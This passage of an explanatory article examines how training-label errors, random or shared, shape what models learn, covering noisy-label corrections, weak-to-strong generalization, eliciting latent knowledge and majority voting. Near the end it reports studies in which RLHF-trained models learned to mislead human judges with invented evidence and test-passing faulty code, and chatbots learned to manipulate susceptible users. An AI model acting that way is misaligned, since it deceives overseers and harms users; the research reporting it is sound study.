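- **σ(*i*, *j*, *t*)** is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. The same person might mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on Monday and false on Friday.

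An S-shaped function turns the sum into the probability that the labeller gives the correct answer. For tasks without a single right answer, Chew and colleagues add a term δ(*i*, *j*), which lets each labeller have their own stable interpretation.

They tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four labellers said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same labellers saw everyone's labels and explanations, without knowing whose they were, and judged whether each one made sense.

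Chew and colleagues first treated the label that the four people had most often judged sensible as correct, and counted any other label as an error. By this measure, the odds of an error varied more between items than between labellers (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's log-odds scale). The odds were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, so a typical labeller made errors on roughly 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. Sentence length and the number of shared words made almost no difference.

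Part of the ninefold effect comes from how Chew and colleagues defined ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous if the labellers had accepted more than one label for it, and labellers will inevitably disagree with the consensus more often on such items. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the measure comes from the labels themselves, and use it to describe where errors cluster rather than what causes them.

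They then counted a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected their own explanation. The typical labeller rejected around 7%, although this figure is very uncertain because there were only four labellers. Almost all the measurable variation was now between labellers (standard deviation 1.19) rather than between items (0.05). People were also less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous items. When they had disagreed with the group on those items, they usually still thought they had a good reason.

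In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues looked at who accepted whose explanations. The typical explanation had about a 90% chance of acceptance. Some judges were consistently stricter than others, and some pairs accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in VariErr reflects stable differences in interpretation rather than carelessness. They add that the same pattern could arise if two labellers shared a bad shortcut, or if experts agreed with experts and novices with novices.

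The study is less informative about slips because nobody labelled the same item twice. The two "occasions" in the data are two ways of scoring a single label, one of which takes the explanation into account. To measure slips properly, researchers would have to give labellers the same items again after they had forgotten their first answers.

Shared errors are harder still to detect, because the first analysis treats the labellers' own consensus as the correct label. By that standard, sixteenth-century physicians who agreed about leeches would all have been correct. Repeating a question can expose slips, and rewording it can expose ambiguity, but finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the group.

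### When the auditors are wrong

Anyone who audits labels makes errors too, and these can push the measured rate up or down. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, that the auditor misses a share *m* of the wrong ones, and that she mistakenly rejects a share *a* of the correct ones. She will report an error rate of

*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*a*.

Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and an auditor misses a quarter of those and rejects 2% of the correct labels. She reports an error rate of 4.2%, which is not far from the true rate, but nearly half of the labels she rejects are correct. When errors are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce a large share of the rejections, so Wei and colleagues were right to inspect each mismatch by hand.

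One way to measure *m* and *a* is to plant claims whose correct label the researchers already know. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact*, where PhD-level specialists checked long research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests. The researchers made most of these by altering a real sentence to make it wrong, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

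The specialists labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their 39% error rate may not apply to ordinary claims, because about four in five of the test claims were false, and Huang and colleagues had designed the errors to look realistic. Someone who marked every test claim "unsupported" would have scored about 80%. But the result does show that careful people can miss a lot. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected every true test claim, they must have accepted about a quarter of the false ones.

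The specialists did much better when they could review an AI system's verdicts and evidence. Huang and colleagues asked them to change their labels only if the system's case was stronger. After three rounds, each with a better system, their accuracy on the tests reached 90.9%.

The improvement came about because specialists switched from a wrong label to the system's correct verdict in 22.4% of cases, and from a correct label to the system's wrong verdict in only 2.8%. In another 11.2%, both the specialist and the system were wrong, and the specialist never found the right answer. Huang and colleagues knew about those errors only because they had planted them. In an ordinary audit, the specialist and the system would have agreed, and the label would have passed.

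## What does a model learn when labels are wrong at random?

No audit finds every wrong label, so some will probably end up in training. If the errors are random, such as a tired labeller's slips, the model can still become more accurate than its labels. Suppose labellers review 1,000 true statements that the model can't distinguish from one another, and mislabel 200 of them "false" at random. The model's best prediction for each statement is then an 80% chance of "true". If the developer counts any prediction above 50% as "true", the model classifies all 1,000 statements correctly, compared with the labellers' 800.

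### Why random errors cancel out

Let *p* be the probability that a statement is true given its features, which are whatever the model can use to judge it, such as its wording and subject. Let *r* be the share of labels that random errors flip. A statement can get the label "true" because it is true and the labeller marked it correctly, or because it is false and the labeller slipped. So

P(label "true") = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*.

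Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label "true") − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p* − ½).

If *r* is below ½, 1 − 2*r* is positive, so the label "true" is more likely than "false" exactly when the statement is more likely to be true than false. At *r* = ½ the labels are no better than coin tosses, and above ½ the model learns the opposite of the truth.

If 20% of labels are flipped at random (*r* = 0.2) and 95% of statements of a given kind are true (*p* = 0.95), the chance of a "true" label is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. A classifier trained with the usual loss will predict about 77% for these statements. Because that is above 50%, its verdict is "true", which is right for 95% of them even though only 80% of their labels are right. A developer who knows *r* can also recover *p*, since (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.95.

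A test set with the same errors would hide the improvement, because the classifier would match only 77% of the test labels. Even a perfect classifier would match only 80%.

The derivation assumes that the model learns how often each kind of statement gets each label. A large network that trains for too long on too little data can instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

### When one kind of error is more common

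Strict labellers might reject many true statements but accept few false ones. Let *a* be the share of true statements that they mark "false", and *b* the share of false statements that they mark "true". The formula becomes

P(label "true") = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

Suppose annotators label true statements "false" at a rate of *a* = 0.3 and false statements "true" at a rate of *b* = 0.1. A statement that is 60% likely to be true then gets the label "true" only 46% of the time, so a cutoff of one half wrongly classifies it as false. The right cutoff is the chance that a statement 50% likely to be true gets the label "true", which is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, or 40% here. As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, the errors don't change how the statements rank. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point about errors of this type, that a model can learn the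 best possible scores directly from the noisy labels and the only difficulty is finding the threshold.

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the version with a single error rate in 1988. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) extended it to unequal rates and gave two ways to correct for them. One is to weight a classifier's mistakes according to the label. In the example above, a mistake on a statement labelled "true" would count for 0.6 and a mistake on one labelled "false" for 0.4, because strict labellers label many true statements "false".

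The other is to change the loss. Write L(true) for the ordinary loss when the label is "true" and L(false) for the ordinary loss when it is "false". The corrected losses are

- for the label "true": [(1 − *b*) L(true) − *a* L(false)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)
- for the label "false": [(1 − *a*) L(false) − *b* L(true)] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Suppose both error rates are 20% and a classifier gives a true statement a probability of 95%. Its ordinary loss is 0.05 if the label is "true" and 3.00 if it is "false". The corrected losses are −0.93 and 3.98. Since 80% of true statements are labelled "true", the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.93) + 0.2 × 3.98, or about 0.05. This equals the ordinary loss with correct labels, so on average the wrong labels no longer affect training.

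*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) confirms that the correction can produce a negative loss. This is acceptable because only the average loss has to be correct. The correction also spreads the individual losses further apart, so the developer needs more examples to estimate the average well.

### What random errors cost

The first effect of random errors is that the developer needs more data. An error rate of *r* multiplies the difference between how often true and false statements get the label "true" by 1 − 2*r*. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many examples, so the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2*r*)². The developer needs about 13% more labels at an error rate of 3%, 2.8 times as many at 20%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. The guarantee that Natarajan and colleagues proved for the corrected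 loss scales in the same way.

In their experiments on an artificial dataset with two features, a standard classifier reached 90.8% accuracy with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of the labels flipped. It needed no correction because labels in both classes were flipped at the same rate. On a set of only 270 heart-patient records, however, the accuracy of a classifier trained with the corrected loss fell from 83% with 20% of the labels flipped to 57% with 40% flipped. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored about 56%.

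Random label errors also distort the classifier's confidence. If *r* is 0.2 and the developer skips the correction, the classifier will assign about an 80% probability of being true to a statement that is certainly true and 20% to one that is certainly false. This matters little if the developer only needs a verdict, but a great deal for Trott's proposal to clamp the label to "true".

Clamping multiplies how common an answer is by the probability that it is labelled "true", so a model can repeat a sufficiently popular falsehood even if the labellers' only errors are random slips. In the mirror example, the superstition is favoured 80–20. If the labellers always know the right answer but slip on 20% of paragraphs, the products are 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for the superstition and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 for the broken glass, so the clamped model predicts seven years of bad luck half the time. A classifier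 that had learned the same label rates would reject the superstition every time. The developer could avoid this problem by correcting the probabilities before multiplying, or by using a classifier to choose among draft answers.

Any such correction requires an estimate of *r*. The obvious way to get one is to have careful people recheck a random sample of the labels. If they find 100 errors in 500 labels, the estimate is 20%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. Within that range, a classifier's output of 77% corrects to 90% if *r* is 16.5%, but to an impossible 101% if *r* is 23.5%.

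Error rates can be chosen or estimated without trusted labels. Natarajan and colleagues tried several values and kept those that worked best on held-out noisy data. They found that the method usually did nearly as well with somewhat wrong rates. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates *b* as the lowest probability of a "true" label that a model predicts for any item, because a statement that is certainly false can get that label only by mistake. This overestimates *b* if the data contain no such statements.

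### Image classifiers with mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. With 100 added, only about 11 in 101 labels were right, and among images of a given digit, each wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. The best network still identified 91% of the test images correctly.

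To reach 90% accuracy, the networks needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or 23 times as many. The squared rule predicts about 21 times as many, because the right digit's lead over the others shrinks from 1/11 to 1/51.

Training can tolerate fewer random errors in truth labels than in digit labels. With ten digits, random errors are spread over nine wrong answers, so the right one can be the most common label even when nearly 90% of labels are wrong. A true statement has only one possible wrong label, so the right one is the most common only when fewer than 50% of labels are wrong.

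### Language models with noisy rewards

Most of the recent evidence on language models comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program rewards answers that match an answer key or pass tests. If the key or a test is wrong, the program rewards wrong answers, much as training on a wrong truth label would.

The theory also applies quite well to training with a checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed mathematically that whether the model improves depends on 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* is now the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If this number is positive, the model improves, and more noise only slows it down. At 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as it would without noise. If the number is negative, the model gets worse. In their test on a small model learning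 to write Python, the switch between improving and getting worse came where they had predicted. However, their claim that noise doesn't affect the final accuracy assumes unlimited training, which no developer can provide.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much incorrect rewards lower a model's score under a fixed budget. They trained Qwen3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 simple programming problems. For each group of answers to a problem, they reversed all the test results with a set probability. The average score was 0.890 without reversals. It fell by less than one percentage point at error rates up to 20%, by 2 points at 30%, and sharply at 40% and above. These estimates are rough. At a 20% error rate, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 1.8.

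This setup made learning easier for the model, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time it returned to a problem. A problem with reversed results on one pass would usually have correct results on the next, whereas a wrong label in a dataset stays wrong on every pass.

Errors that stayed in the data did more damage in Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They trained a smaller Qwen model on 800 maths problems after replacing some of the correct answers with strings it was unlikely to produce. Its average score on six sets of maths problems was 44.5 with 10% of the answers wrong, 38.7 with 30% wrong and 36.1 with 50% wrong, compared with 24.8 before training.

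Yang and colleagues also found that the model could give better answers than its labels. When half the labels were wrong, its most frequent answers to the mislabelled problems at first improved about as quickly as its answers to the correctly labelled ones, presumably because what it learned from the correct labels carried over. Later, its answers to the mislabelled problems fell behind. Yang and colleagues then replaced a label with the model's most frequent answer if that answer stayed the same and became steadily more common. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9. The method depends on the model's most frequent answer usually being right, which is more plausible for school mathematics than for popular myths.

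### Errors that aren't really random

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained only on wrong answers did nearly as well on one maths test as a model trained on correct ones. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those "wrong" answers and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed the right answers, training on wrong answers reduced accuracy by 1.5% when these made up 10% of the data and by 9.8% when they made up all of it.

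Zhu and Kang also tested a correction from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, which adapts the idea behind the corrected loss to rewards. Cai and colleagues had reported results nearly as good as training without noise. Zhu and Kang gave the method the true error rates and still found no consistent benefit when half the answers were wrong.

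The likely reason is that their errors weren't random. The wrong answers in their maths data were ones the same model had given earlier, so it already tended to give them. During training it received higher rewards on them than on correct answers. Human errors did similar damage. In a sample of 600 questions paired with database queries, Zhu and Kang corrected faults in 372. Models trained on the original sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

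All the formulas above assume that the chance of an error can depend on whether a statement is true, but not on anything else about the statement. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers violate this assumption, for example when a checker accepts a wrong answer because it contains a stock phrase. They report that their corrections still helped in tests with such errors.

A model can still learn the right verdict if the error rate varies between statements, as long as the rate stays below one half for each kind of statement the model can tell apart, because most labels of each kind are then correct. Chew and colleagues found error rates for sentence pairs of 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. With those rates, a classifier could still reach the right verdict on both kinds.

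However, its corrected probabilities would be wrong. If the developer used a single error rate of 20% for everything, the correction for a clear statement that is certainly true would give (0.94 − 0.2)/0.6, or 123%. For an ambiguous one, it would give (0.65 − 0.2)/0.6, or 75%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the corrected loss to error rates that vary by item, but a developer would have to know the rate for each item.

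Once more than half the labels for some kind of statement are wrong, even the verdict is wrong. In the leeches example, 95% of the labels were wrong, so *r* is 0.95 and 1 − 2*r* is −0.9.

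## What does a model learn when labellers share a mistake?

Suppose labellers mark 1,000 statements about health as true or false and get 100 wrong. If the errors are random, a classifier can still learn the right verdict on nearly everything. But suppose all 100 errors are on statements that antibiotics cure colds. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work against viruses, but every labeller believes the myth and marks these statements "true". The error rate is still 10%, but a classifier trained on these labels will learn to label such statements true.

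All the labels for these statements are wrong, so correct labels can't outnumber the mistakes. More labels from the same people would only reinforce the myth, and correcting for a 10% rate of random errors would make the classifier assign it an even higher probability of being true.

As in the leeches example, a classifier gets a lower loss by repeating the labellers' mistake than by being right. At least two rules would achieve that lower loss: "tell the truth, except about antibiotics and colds" and "say what the labellers would say". Both rules give the same labels to all 1,000 statements, but they give different answers about a misconception that the labellers hold but didn't label, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that has learned the second rule will repeat all the labellers' misconceptions, whereas the first rule limits its errors to antibiotics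 and colds.

### Reporting beliefs or predicting verdicts

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this ambiguity into a research problem. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. It might predict a picture of the diamond because a thief is going to tamper with the camera. Its internal calculations must account for the tampering to produce that prediction, but a person who looks at the picture sees only a diamond. The model's knowledge of the tampering is *latent* because people can't observe it.

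A developer could try to extract that knowledge by adding a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would label simple cases in which they are sure what happened. The developer would train the reporter on those labels and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated cases.

Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that would do equally well in training:

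- The **direct translator** finds what the predicting part has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

If a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

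The human simulator and the direct translator fit correct labels equally well, but a labelling mistake favours the simulator because only the simulator reproduces it. Christiano and colleagues thought mistakes were the easier part of the problem, though, and they suggested several ways to reduce or tolerate them. A developer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. An AI critic could point out how the labeller might have gone wrong. Or the developer could search for the few examples that push the reporter towards simulating people, and relabel or remove those examples.

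These suggestions suit rare mistakes better than widely shared ones. The labellers in the antibiotics example are confident, so penalising only confident judgements would change nothing, and a tenth of the dataset is too much to treat as a few outliers. A critic might help if the labellers were willing to consider its criticisms.

Even perfect labels don't determine which of the two reporters training produces. A developer could favour simpler reporters, since translating a fact the model has already worked out should be easier than imitating human reasoning. But as Astral Codex Ten explains, if the model represents the vault atom by atom, finding the diamond among the atoms may be more complicated than predicting what a person would guess.

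The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Christiano worked, then held a contest for better ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers vary a great deal but still don't depend on what the model has worked out.

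These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the model reasons, so they rejected any method for which they could conceive of a single failure. A rejected method might still work on the models people actually build.

### What the theorems prove

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formulated the problem mathematically. They call a model that answers as its labeller would judge an *evaluation simulator*, since the labeller needn't be human. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Later it has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Even if every training label was right, the training doesn't determine whether the model will then predict the code's correctness or the engineer's opinion of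 it.

In this framework, a model is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. It earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the labeller's best guess and 0 otherwise. The model is *robustly capable* if it always gives the answer with the highest expected reward, even when circumstances change.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers labels that contain mistakes. Let *Y* be the truth, *E* the labeller's verdict and *x* everything the model can observe. The labeller makes *learnable* mistakes if, for some question in training,

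the most probable value of *E* given *x* ≠ the most probable value of *Y* given *x*.

According to the theorem, every robustly capable model is then an evaluation simulator. The proof is that training rewards the model for matching *E*, so its best answer is the most probable verdict, which on this question differs from the answer to which the model itself assigns the highest probability.

This definition of a learnable mistake excludes random slips. If a labeller wrongly marks 20% of true statements "false", the most probable verdict on a true statement is still "true", and a model earns the most reward by giving its best estimate of the truth. The antibiotics myth counts because the most probable verdict on it is wrong. As before, a mistake is learnable when labellers are wrong more than half the time about some kind of statement that the model can recognise. A myth that only 35% of labellers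 believe is not learnable unless the model can identify the labeller, in which case it earns the most reward by giving each labeller the answer that labeller expects.

The proof covers only the model's answers under training conditions. It doesn't show which of the two rules a model would learn from the antibiotics labels, because a model that told the truth about everything else would also earn full reward.

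Theorem 5.2 covers the case where labels are perfect throughout training but the labeller would make mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable models, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under those assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator. For the proof, Friedl and colleagues compare a reward for saying what is most probably true with a reward for matching the labeller. The same answers are best under both rewards throughout training, but the best answers differ where the labeller errs. A method that could produce any model that does well in training could therefore produce one that is optimal for the second reward.

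"May" is much weaker than "is likely to", and the assumption of indifference already contains most of the conclusion. By similar reasoning, training may produce a model that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues used this example but set it aside because they expected ordinary training techniques to prevent it. The theorem does show that a developer can't be certain of getting an honest model by rewarding behaviour alone, but it doesn't give the probability of getting a dishonest one. That probability depends on what neural networks tend to learn when several rules fit their data, which has to be tested by experiment.

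The framework also assumes that the model and the labeller have the same concepts, that every question has a clear meaning, and that the model is never wrong about what it observes. These assumptions mostly make honesty easier to achieve, so relaxing them probably wouldn't solve the developer's problem. But real models aren't perfectly capable, and a model too weak to predict its labellers' mistakes can't copy them reliably. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the model's answers affect only its reward, so it doesn't cover a model that changes the labeller's mind. Friedl and colleagues say their results extend to systems that don't pursue goals, such as Scientist AI, a proposal that tries to solve the problem partly by recording who said what.

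### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

To find out how much of a labeller's error a model copies, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for fallible people. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the *supervisor*, on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels.
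3. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In a small image test, for example, the supervisor labelled 56.6% of pictures correctly, the student 64.2%, and the model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student closed 42% of the gap between the other two (7.6 of 18.3 percentage points), whereas it would have closed none of it by copying the supervisor perfectly.

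On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor roughly at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. Recovery was lowest, usually about 10%, in predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like the labelling that developers pay for.

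The students were more accurate than their labels, even though they were trained to reproduce those labels. But they also copied many of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that in many cases students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

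The student copied more of the supervisor's mistakes as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovery by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expected that simple training on unlimited data would lead the student to copy the supervisor perfectly.

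Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to human labellers. A small model's odd mistakes may be hard for a large model to predict. Human mistakes may be easier, because the large model's training text includes an enormous amount about how people think. Burns and colleagues also made artificial labels whose mistakes were either easy or impossible for the student to predict, and students generalised better when the mistakes were harder to predict. Popular myths are probably easy to predict, because claims such as "antibiotics cure colds" appear many times in the text a model learns from before it is trained on any labels.

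Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the models were close in size, it made little difference or did some harm. The method works if the student's own predictions are better than the labels, which is likely when GPT-4 is learning from a model like GPT-2. If the student has learned the same myth as its labellers, the extra term would reinforce it.

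Theoretical work since then mostly supports the pessimistic reading. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy, which come mainly from the supervisor's quality and the training objective. For tasks with numerical answers, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that reproduces a shared error exactly doesn't disagree with its supervisor, so the guaranteed improvement is zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training on biased labels isn't *consistent*, meaning the student doesn't get arbitrarily close to the truth however much data it sees.

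A more practical approach is to work out which labels to trust. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. It would also keep every label that expresses a confident misconception. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a network to judge each label from a model's internal activity, which might catch errors that the supervisor is sure about. The paper notes that students still lag behind models trained on correct labels. The network also presumably has to learn from some labels whose accuracy is already known, and nobody has such labels for a misconception that everyone shares.

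### Training on easy questions only

Developers could also leave out any question that labellers might get wrong. The training labels would then all be correct. The remaining danger, described in Theorem 5.2, would be that the model goes wrong on questions beyond the labellers' ability.

Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people do on them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles too, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

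The language results were better. Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They kept the number of training examples fixed and used only correct labels. Accuracy generally rose when they included harder questions, but large models trained only on easy ones often did well. Training on the 30% of questions that GPT-4 ranked easiest also worked very well. But the ranking was rough. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, even when the extra text made them easier for small models, so some of the "easy" training set may not have been easy.

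In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that language models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They pointed out that easy labels are cheaper to collect and contain fewer errors, so a developer might prefer them even when the hard questions matter more. Canavan and colleagues have since warned that the usual test datasets may make such methods look better than they are.

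All these tests use hard questions with known answers, and a model can fail them simply because it can't work out the answer. To tell an honest model from an evaluation simulator, researchers need questions that the model can answer and that its labellers would confidently get wrong. Most hard chess puzzles don't meet this requirement, because there is no popular wrong move for the model to imitate. Very simple questions can meet it, such as "Do antibiotics cure colds?" A developer who selects simple questions could therefore still include plenty of shared errors, so the selection has to depend on how reliable the labellers are and not on how hard the question looks.

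### Models trained to make systematic errors

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right one in its internal activity. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 quirky models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

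They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. A probe trained on Alice's examples could have learned either what is true or what the model was about to say, since these matched. They differed on Bob's examples, where the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful behaviour, so it had mostly learned what is true.

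In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe trained on Bob's labels averaged 0.53, and one trained on correct labels averaged 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that difference, for a score of about 0.79. It recovered 92% of the difference on two datasets but only 40% on science questions, and on two others the difference was too small for the percentage to mean much. A separate detector, which learned what the models' activity normally looked like on Alice's easy questions, was good at flagging Bob's questions.

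These results show that training a model to give wrong answers doesn't have to erase the right ones. They are less reassuring about errors that labellers share. Mallen and colleagues had also taught each model the correct answers, in Alice's name, whereas labellers who all believe a myth supply no such examples. They also trained the successful probes on correct labels. When they trained probes on Bob's answers instead, the probes didn't switch to the right answers for Alice, although the model did. A developer whose labels contain a shared error has only the equivalent of Bob's answers. Probes that need no labels avoid this problem in principle, but they did worse here.

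### When the model can influence its labellers

In all these experiments, the labels were fixed before training began. When developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model's answers can also affect how often people make mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and compared those judgements with the known answers.

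People approved of the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. Nobody had asked the models to do this, but answers that got past the labellers had earned more reward.

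The time limit probably made the effect larger, since someone with an hour would catch more errors. But labellers who work through thousands of items are usually in a hurry too. Wen and colleagues also tried a type of probe that can detect deception that researchers have deliberately planted in a model, but it didn't work on these unplanned errors. That is some reason to doubt that the success with Alice and Bob would carry over to models that have become misleading by accident.

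Later in 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Such a rare weakness would hardly have affected the average reward across all users, but it became worth exploiting because the chatbots could tell from the conversation which users had it.

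## Can several fallible labellers replace a single authority?

If different people make different mistakes, a developer can ask several of them to label each statement and use the majority's answer, so no single person has to be the authority. The chosen label is then wrong only when most of the group make the same mistake.

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when taking a majority vote helps. His *jury theorem* covers groups whose members make mistakes independently of one another. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller one's, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong, that probability approaches 0. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes theorems of this kind as the technical core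 of the argument that democracies tend to make correct decisions.

Suppose five independent labellers are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.94.

The error rate falls from 20% to 6%, and with nine labellers it falls to 2%.

Suppose all five labellers believe the same myths, which make them wrong about 10% of the statements. Each labeller is still right 80% of the time overall, so each must be right about eight in nine of the other statements. The majority is right about 98.8% of those other statements and wrong about all the myths, which makes it right about 89% of the time overall. Adding more labellers who believe the same myths cannot raise this above 90%.

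Pooling also changes the mix of errors. In this example, shared errors make up half of each labeller's errors but about nine-tenths of the majority vote's errors. Voting removes most of the random errors, which a model could have learned to ignore, but keeps all the shared ones, which the model is likely to copy.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If *N* labellers are each right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between one being right and another being right, the share of them who are right has a variance of

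[*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*] × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

By this measure, *N* labellers are equivalent to only *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones. In the example with shared myths, ρ is about 0.44, so the five labellers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more labellers could not raise this above 2.25.

Majority voting can make labels worse. If 60% of people believe a myth, a single labeller picked at random gets it right 40% of the time. A majority of five gets it right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%. The vote would still usually be wrong about the myth even if the labellers' average accuracy over the whole dataset were excellent.

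### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A simple vote counts careful and careless labellers equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each labeller is when nobody knows the right answers. Their own problem, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, was to work out patients' true responses from the recorded ones. For labels of "true" and "false", the method goes like this:

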